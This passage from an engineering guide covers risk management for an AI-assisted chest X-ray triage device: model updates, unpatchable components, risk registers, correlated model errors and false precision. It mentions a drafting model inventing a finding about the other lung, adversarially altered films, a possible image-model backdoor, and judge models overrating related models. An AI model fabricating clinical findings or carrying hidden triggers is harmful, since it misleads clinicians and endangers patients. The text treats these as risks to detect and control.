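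In the first test, the new version never gets the side wrong, but 310 drafts contain an extra sentence describing the other lung as normal. The device sent no information about the other lung, so the model invented this finding. The integrator changes the instructions to forbid such additions and repeats all 3,000 drafts, because the new wording could have affected the other drafts too. This time, no draft contains an invented finding, and the device's checks reject only 6 drafts, or 0.2%.

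The new version then runs silently at two hospitals for two weeks, writing drafts that the integrator reviews but the radiologists do not see. IMDRF recommends this kind of trial and a staged release. On 12 April, one hospital starts using the new version.

Under the plan, the integrator will return to the old version if radiologists correct more than 5% of the new version's drafts, compared with about 3% for the old one. In the first week they correct 36 of 400, or 9%. The new version uses "cannot be excluded" for findings of medium certainty, and the radiologists read this as a weaker warning than the "probable" they were used to. The integrator returns the hospital to the old version the same day, which is possible only because the supplier still runs it.

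The integrator then fixes the wording for each degree of certainty, adds a check for it to the test set, and repeats the tests and the trial. The second trial succeeds, and all hospitals have the new version by 18 May. If the trial had failed, the integrator would have switched off drafting on 31 May. Radiologists would then have written their own reports, and the device would have kept sorting films.

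An unannounced change would skip all these steps. The integrator's weekly test might reveal it after a few days, and until then only the checks in the device would protect patients. The device should record the model version that the service returns with every draft, so the integrator can find the affected reports later.

### Devices that cannot be patched

Sometimes a flaw can't be repaired. The volunteers who maintain the library may have stopped work, the device's computer may be too small to run a newer model, or retraining may not remove the weakness. The headline of an interview by Zorz (2026) sums up the usual advice: *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*.

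Handling an ordinary flaw mostly means limiting who can reach the device. In Help Net Security's *Yes, but securely* (2026), the digital director of Italy's Istituto Nazionale Tumori, a cancer hospital, describes dividing the network so that each system can communicate only with the systems it needs. If an attacker takes over one computer, the hospital can isolate it and keep the rest running. The hospital also practises working without its systems. A nurse who cannot open a chemotherapy plan uses an authorised alternative source rather than giving drugs from memory.

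Isolation protects the X-ray device's old library fairly well. It offers less protection against a weakness in the image model, because the device has to receive the films that could exploit it. The integrator can accept only signed films, stop using the model for the affected group of patients, or switch the model off. With the model off, the device can still put portable films first and enforce the maximum waiting time. Hospitals need to know when this happens, because staff who rely on the device may otherwise assume that the model has checked a film low in the queue.

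If the remaining risk is too high, the integrator has to withdraw the device. IMDRF advises giving users a clear timeline, the reason and an alternative. The integrator should keep the weights, test films and logs after the last device is out of service, because a missed collapsed lung may lead to an investigation years later.

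## Combining the risks of all components in one view

The integrator of the X-ray device now has a supplier file, SOUP records, test reports, an SBOM, a threat analysis and a list of known flaws. Different teams keep these records and rate risk on different scales. If the integrator can fix only one problem this month, it may have to compare the risk of a crash in the inference library with the risk of an attack on the image model, and no single record is enough to make that comparison.

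### Three teams, three scales

| Team | What it rates | Rating for the image model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Probability and severity of harm | Misses 6.4% of collapsed lungs; a patient can die |
| Security | How easily someone could carry out an attack | Medium feasibility |
| Purchasing | Whether the supplier can meet the requirements | Creator not qualified |

The safety team follows ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Medical devices* (2025), the final draft of ISO's guidance on machine learning, states that general AI standards instead define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That definition suits business risks because it includes events such as a supplier's likely bankruptcy, even if no patient would be affected.

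The security team rates exploitability instead of probability because, as FDA explains in its 2026 cybersecurity guidance, neither past incidents nor modelling can show how likely an attack is. The safety and security teams can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same fault. FDA describes a software error that the safety team accepts because users rarely trigger it, but an attacker who learns of the error can trigger it continuously. The image model is an extreme case, since its miss rate of 6.4% could approach 100% on films that an attacker has altered.

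For devices already in use, FDA combined the two scales in 2016. It recommends rating how exploitable a flaw is and how badly a patient would be hurt if someone exploited it. A flaw that changes the reading on a thermometer may therefore matter much less than one that changes the dose from an insulin pump. The National Law Review describes the result as a matrix for deciding whether the risk is controlled or uncontrolled. FDA does not count the loss of confidential information as patient harm, so the security team may worry about a flaw that the safety team would not consider dangerous.

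### Why multiplying or averaging the ratings fails

Ratings such as low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without showing how far apart they are. Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 does not add that information. Suppose flaw A rates high for severity and low for exploitability, and flaw B rates medium for both. Multiplying the numbers gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 4, so B comes first. Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 5 would preserve their order equally well, but A would then score 5 and B would still score 4, so A would come first even though the flaws are the same.

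Averaging also allows a good rating on one scale to cancel out a bad one on another. For example, a fatal flaw in a library would look moderate if the library's supplier were rated excellent.

Multiplied ratings can also put the smaller risk first. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-level scales, the car rates 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane rates 4 and 1. The car therefore scores 6 and the plane 4, although the plane leaks 200 litres a year, nearly eight times the car's 26. Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, which is too high for half a litre a week, so his example is stronger than he claims.

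Many teams combine ratings in a risk matrix, a table that turns a frequency and a severity into a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating. When the more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, as is common in safety work, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random ones.

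A small matrix shows how this is possible. Let frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and let the true risk be their product. The matrix rates a hazard "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one of them is above. Suppose the two values add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with values of 0.4 and 0.35 then rates low and has a true risk of 0.14, while one with 0.7 and 0.05 rates medium and has a true risk of only 0.035. Every medium hazard in this example has a lower true risk than every low one, so a manager who fixed the medium hazards first would do worse than one who chose at random.

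Engineers still use these matrices widely. An article in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes a review of 30 papers that promote risk matrices as best practice and demonstrate their use. The reviewers think that several flaws are inherent in the method but that some can be corrected.

Adding ratings is easier to defend if each step on every scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, because the ratings then act as logarithms and adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Car makers add ratings for severity, exposure and controllability under ISO 26262. Krisper describes those scales as logarithmic but still objects to adding them. CVSS scores and purchasing grades are not related in this way.

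Cox advises using risk matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgments behind them. Krisper would replace matrices with real quantities and ranges. His approach works for anything an integrator can measure, such as a miss rate or the time taken to notice a fault, but not for the likelihood of an attack if FDA is right that nobody can quantify it. A combined view therefore has to show both the measured quantities and the judgments about attack likelihood without merging them into one score.

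### What a combined register needs

The integrator can keep the combined view as a register with six elements.

| Element | Purpose | Entry for the image model |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier | Connects the records of all the teams | Hash of the fine-tuned weights |
| Dependency graph | Shows what the component came from and what uses it | Comes from the university group's file; runs on the inference library |
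| Link to a hazard | States what a failure does to a patient | Missed collapsed lung; the patient waits |
| Shared scale of harm | Makes failures comparable | Number of patients harmed |
| Evidence mark | Separates measurements, judgments and gaps | Miss rate measured; absence of a backdoor unknown |
| Owner and review trigger | Makes someone responsible for updates | Lead engineer; any retraining or newly published attack |

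The identifier is easy to neglect. Purchasing may file the image model under the university group's name and the safety team under "classifier 3.0", while the SBOM lists a hash. A search for any one of these will miss the other records. Zhang and colleagues found similar fragmentation across the industry, where software, hardware, AI models, cloud services and cryptography each have their own kind of bill of materials and practitioners have no shared understanding of how they relate. The hosted language model's entry uses the supplier's name, service name and reported version instead of a hash.

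The dependency graph extends the SBOM's tree of components to the hazards. Part of the graph for the X-ray device might look like this:

```
university group's weights -> image model -> missed collapsed lung -> patient waits
training films -> image model -> missed collapsed lung -> patient waits
inference library -> wrong result -> missed collapsed lung -> patient waits
inference library -> crash -> device stops sorting -> patient waits
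hosted language model -> draft names wrong side -> doctor treats wrong side
```

Each failure needs its own line because some are much harder to notice than others. If the inference library crashes, staff notice immediately, but if it returns slightly wrong numbers, they may not notice for months. Engineers who learn of a new flaw can follow the arrows forward to see whom it could hurt, and investigators can follow them back from an accident to find possible causes.

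A graph can also show problems that no single component's rating would reveal. Sheh and Geappen warn that the risks from different AI suppliers can interact in ways that are hard to deduce. For example, an update to the inference library might slightly change how images are resized. The library would be correct and the weights unchanged, but the model might miss more collapsed lungs because it was trained on images resized the old way.

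The shared scale should cover only harm to people. Financial loss, damage to the firm's reputation and loss of privacy can have their own columns. Converting them all into points would bring back the problem of multiplied ratings.

The evidence mark has three possible values: measured, judged or unknown. An unknown must never count as zero, because the component with the worst documentation would then look safest. For example, a simple count of known faults would make the image model look safer than the inference library.

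The owner should be someone at the integrator, even if another firm caused the problem. Sheh and Geappen's taxonomy can help the owner work out whom to ask. It divides the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and lists the roles within each. For data, they separate the people who create it, those who define a collection, those who store it and those who train models on it. For example, whoever defined the university group's photograph collection may never have stored any of the photographs.

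Some review triggers are dates, such as the end of support for a software component. FDA asks manufacturers to state this date and the level of support each component receives. Other triggers are events, such as a new version from the supplier or a rise in the number of drafts that radiologists correct. FDA also points out that devices in use may run different versions with different risks, so the register needs an entry for every version still in a hospital.

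### Methods that join safety and security

FDA recommends that manufacturers carry out separate safety and security assessments, and asks how they transfer risks from the security assessment to the safety assessment. It refers to two documents on the connection between these assessments, both from AAMI, a US association for medical instrumentation. *Principles for medical device security* (2023), known as TIR57, gives guidance on managing security risks within the ISO 14971 process. *Standard for medical device security* (2023), known as SW96, sets requirements for the same work throughout a device's life.

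The security team passes any attack that could hurt someone to the safety team, which records it as another cause of a hazard and rates the harm. Each team also checks that its safeguards do not create new risks for the other to manage. For example, signing films protects against tampering, but if the device rejects an unsigned film from an old X-ray machine, a critically ill patient could end up at the bottom of the list. The device should put rejected films near the top and alert the staff.

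SW96 covers components and supply-chain vendors, but its scope lists traditional software, programmable logic and hardware without mentioning learned models. The procedure can still handle an altered X-ray, because the safety team can assess the harm from a missed collapsed lung without knowing how the attack caused the error. Finding such attacks is harder, because many security teams start from catalogues of known flaws, which omit most weaknesses in models.

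STPA-Sec extends STPA, a hazard analysis method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to cover deliberate attacks. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of what controls what. They then ask how each control action could lead to a loss. The action might be missing or wrong, come at the wrong time, end too soon or last too long. Finally, they look for accidental and malicious causes.

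The X-ray device's main control action is to move a film to the top of the list. If the device fails to do this for a collapsed lung, the cause could be an ordinary miss, an altered film, a crash in the library or a rejected signature. STPA-Sec puts all four under the same hazard, whichever team would normally deal with them. It also covers cases where nothing has broken, which suits a model that can give a wrong answer while working as designed. But analysts usually find causes by examining how the controller makes decisions, and they cannot read that from a learned model's weights. They have to list conditions in which the model might fail, such as films from portable machines, and the list depends on how well they know the task. STPA-Sec also does not rank the causes it finds.

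An assurance case, the structured argument that ISO/PAS 8800 requires for road vehicles, can combine the results. For the X-ray device, the main claim might be that no patient with a collapsed lung waits longer than a stated limit. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The image model finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs.
- Nobody can alter a film on its way to the device without detection.
- Ordinary software enforces the maximum waiting time even if the model fails.

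The integrator supports the first claim with test results, the second with a security test and the third with conventional software verification. The claim that the image model has no backdoor remains unsupported, so the integrator has to argue that the main claim doesn't depend on this one, here because of the maximum waiting time. People who write an assurance case tend to look for evidence that the product is safe, so someone outside the team should try to refute the argument.

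### Ranking the X-ray device's components

Suppose three flaws become public in the same week, one in each outside component. The flaws and the figures below are invented, but the CVSS scores follow from the formula.

Intruders can read and change draft reports on the language model supplier's servers. The attack is easy and causes a full loss of confidentiality and integrity, so its CVSS score is 9.1. The crash in the inference library scores 7.5. A researcher has published a way to alter films so that the image model misses a collapsed lung. The security team considers that attack complex, which gives it a score of 5.9. By CVSS alone, the integrator would deal with the language model first and the image model last.

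To rank the flaws, the integrator assumes that each one is exploited and asks how much harm it would cause at one hospital. If a manufacturer has no data on the probability of exploitation, FDA allows it to set that probability to one, although FDA prefers a scoring tool. The hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day, and one of them shows a collapsed lung.

patients harmed = collapsed lungs per day × share affected × share harmed despite the safeguards × days until the attack stops

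| Component | CVSS score | Share affected | Harmed despite safeguards | Days | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | 9.1 | 100% | 0.1–1% | 1–7 | 0.001–0.07 |
| Inference library | 7.5 | 100% | 2–10% | 1–3 | 0.02–0.3 |
| Image model | 5.9 | 50–100% | 5–20% | 30–90 | 0.75–18 |

The order reverses. The language model receives only four details of a finding and no patient name, so an intruder has little to steal. If the intruder changes the side in a draft, the device's check blocks it, and the radiologist can check for any other change by comparing the draft with the film. A crash in the library affects every patient, but staff see at once that the device has stopped and can sort films by hand. When the image model misses an altered film, nothing looks wrong, and the hospital finds out only when someone compares the model's findings with the signed reports, which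 this integrator does once a month.

The time until detection accounts for much of the difference. If the integrator compared the reports every week and cut this time to between 7 and 21 days, it would prevent about three quarters of the harm without changing the model.

A list sorted by CVSS score would also omit the image model's ordinary misses, which have no score. The model misses 6.4% of collapsed lungs, or about 23 of this hospital's 365 cases a year. If 5–20% of those patients come to harm, the misses injure one to five people a year, even without an attack.

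The formula leaves out how easy each attack is, so the register should show feasibility in a separate column. The published method makes the image model easier to attack, which is another reason to deal with that model first. If the attack still took six months of expert work, the integrator could reasonably start with the library, which already has a corrected version.

### Components that fail together

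Ranking components one at a time can underestimate the danger if two safeguards depend on the same thing. Engineers allow for such common-cause failures with the beta factor, β, which is the share of one channel's failures that also affect the other. If each of two channels fails on a share p of cases, then approximately

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers independent failures that happen at the same time. If each channel fails on 1% of cases and all failures are independent, β is 0 and both channels fail on 0.01% of cases. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the formula gives 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, nearly eleven times the rate for independent failures.

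Improving the channels then reduces double failures less than engineers might expect. Halving p to 0.5% would cut independent double failures to a quarter, but with β at 0.1 the total would fall only by about half, to 0.052%. If p stayed at 1% and a third channel were exposed to the same causes, all three would still fail together in at least 0.1% of cases.

For hardware, engineers usually choose β from a checklist that covers factors such as physical separation and differences in design. Typical values range from 1% to 10%. These values come from experience with equipment, and learned models have no established equivalent.

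An integrator can estimate how much two models' errors overlap by testing both on the same cases. Suppose the integrator of the X-ray device adds a second image model to check the first, and fine-tunes both from the university group's weights on the same films. Each model misses 32 of the 500 test films that show a collapsed lung. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 2 films. In this invented test they both miss 18, so the second model catches only 14 of the first model's 32 misses, which corresponds to a β of about 0.55.

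The dependency graph shows several possible reasons for the overlap in missed cases, because both models depend on the same starting weights, training films and inference library. A backdoor or a batch of mislabelled films could affect both. Some collapsed lungs are also so small that almost any model would miss them, so starting the second model from different weights would remove only part of the overlap.

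*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Set of test results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
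|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, and in the Hugging Face results a shared base architecture added about 8 percentage points to agreement. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

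The 60% is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It can't serve as a beta factor, because β depends on how often they are wrong together. The measure is meaningless for models that can answer only yes or no, because their wrong answers always match. It is useful for judging a safeguard that runs two language models and raises an alarm when they disagree. When both are wrong, such a safeguard would miss the error 60% of the time at the Helm rate, compared with 33% if the models chose wrong answers at random. The models answered exam questions and rated job applications, so an integrator shouldn't use these percentages for radiology reports.

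Kim and colleagues also tested language models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, because they marked mistakes they shared with those models as correct. An integrator that wants a second language model to check the X-ray device's drafts should first measure how many errors it catches in drafts that people have already checked.

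Adding more models may not help much either. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Shared errors explain only part of this difference, since competent judges would rank some of the same applicants low.

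The X-ray device's maximum waiting time and side check do not use a model, so they cannot share a model's errors. The radiologist is less independent of the image model than they seem, because a blurred film can mislead both.

### False precision

A register like this can make guesses look like measurements. The estimate that 5–20% of patients with missed collapsed lungs would come to harm is a guess, but once it is in a table, a manager may sort by it, and the resulting "18 patients" may appear in a presentation without its range. Readers can see more easily that a red or yellow cell in a matrix is a matter of opinion.

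Ranges and evidence marks reduce this danger. A reader who sees "0.75–18, judged" can tell that the estimate is rough. The ranges also show which comparisons the figures support. The image model's range lies entirely above the other two, so its first place is fairly secure. The ranges for the inference library and the language model overlap, so either could come second.

Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, also gives too wide a range, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. Krisper recommends Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the results. If the values in each range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of the results for the image model lie between 1.5 and 9 patients. This narrower range is only as reliable as the experts' original ranges, which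 are often too narrow.

Some entries should have no range. A backdoor in the image model might affect none of the films or all of them, and a range of 0–100% would be useless to the reader. The integrator should enter "unknown", name the safeguard that limits the harm, and list such entries separately so that readers do not overlook them at the bottom of the ranking.

Estimates improve when people compare them with results. Krisper notes that years can pass between a risk assessment and the event it concerns, and the people who made the assessment may have left by then. The integrator can check some of its figures without waiting for an accident, by inserting simulated misses into the monitoring records and seeing whether the staff notice them within 30 to 90 days.

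The integrator doesn't need a narrow range if the decision would be the same at both ends. Whether the attack on the image model would harm one patient or 18, the integrator should require signed films and compare the reports every week. It also doesn't need to know which of the other two flaws is worse, because it can act on both at once. It can switch off drafting the same day, since radiologists can write their own reports, and test the corrected library in the meantime.
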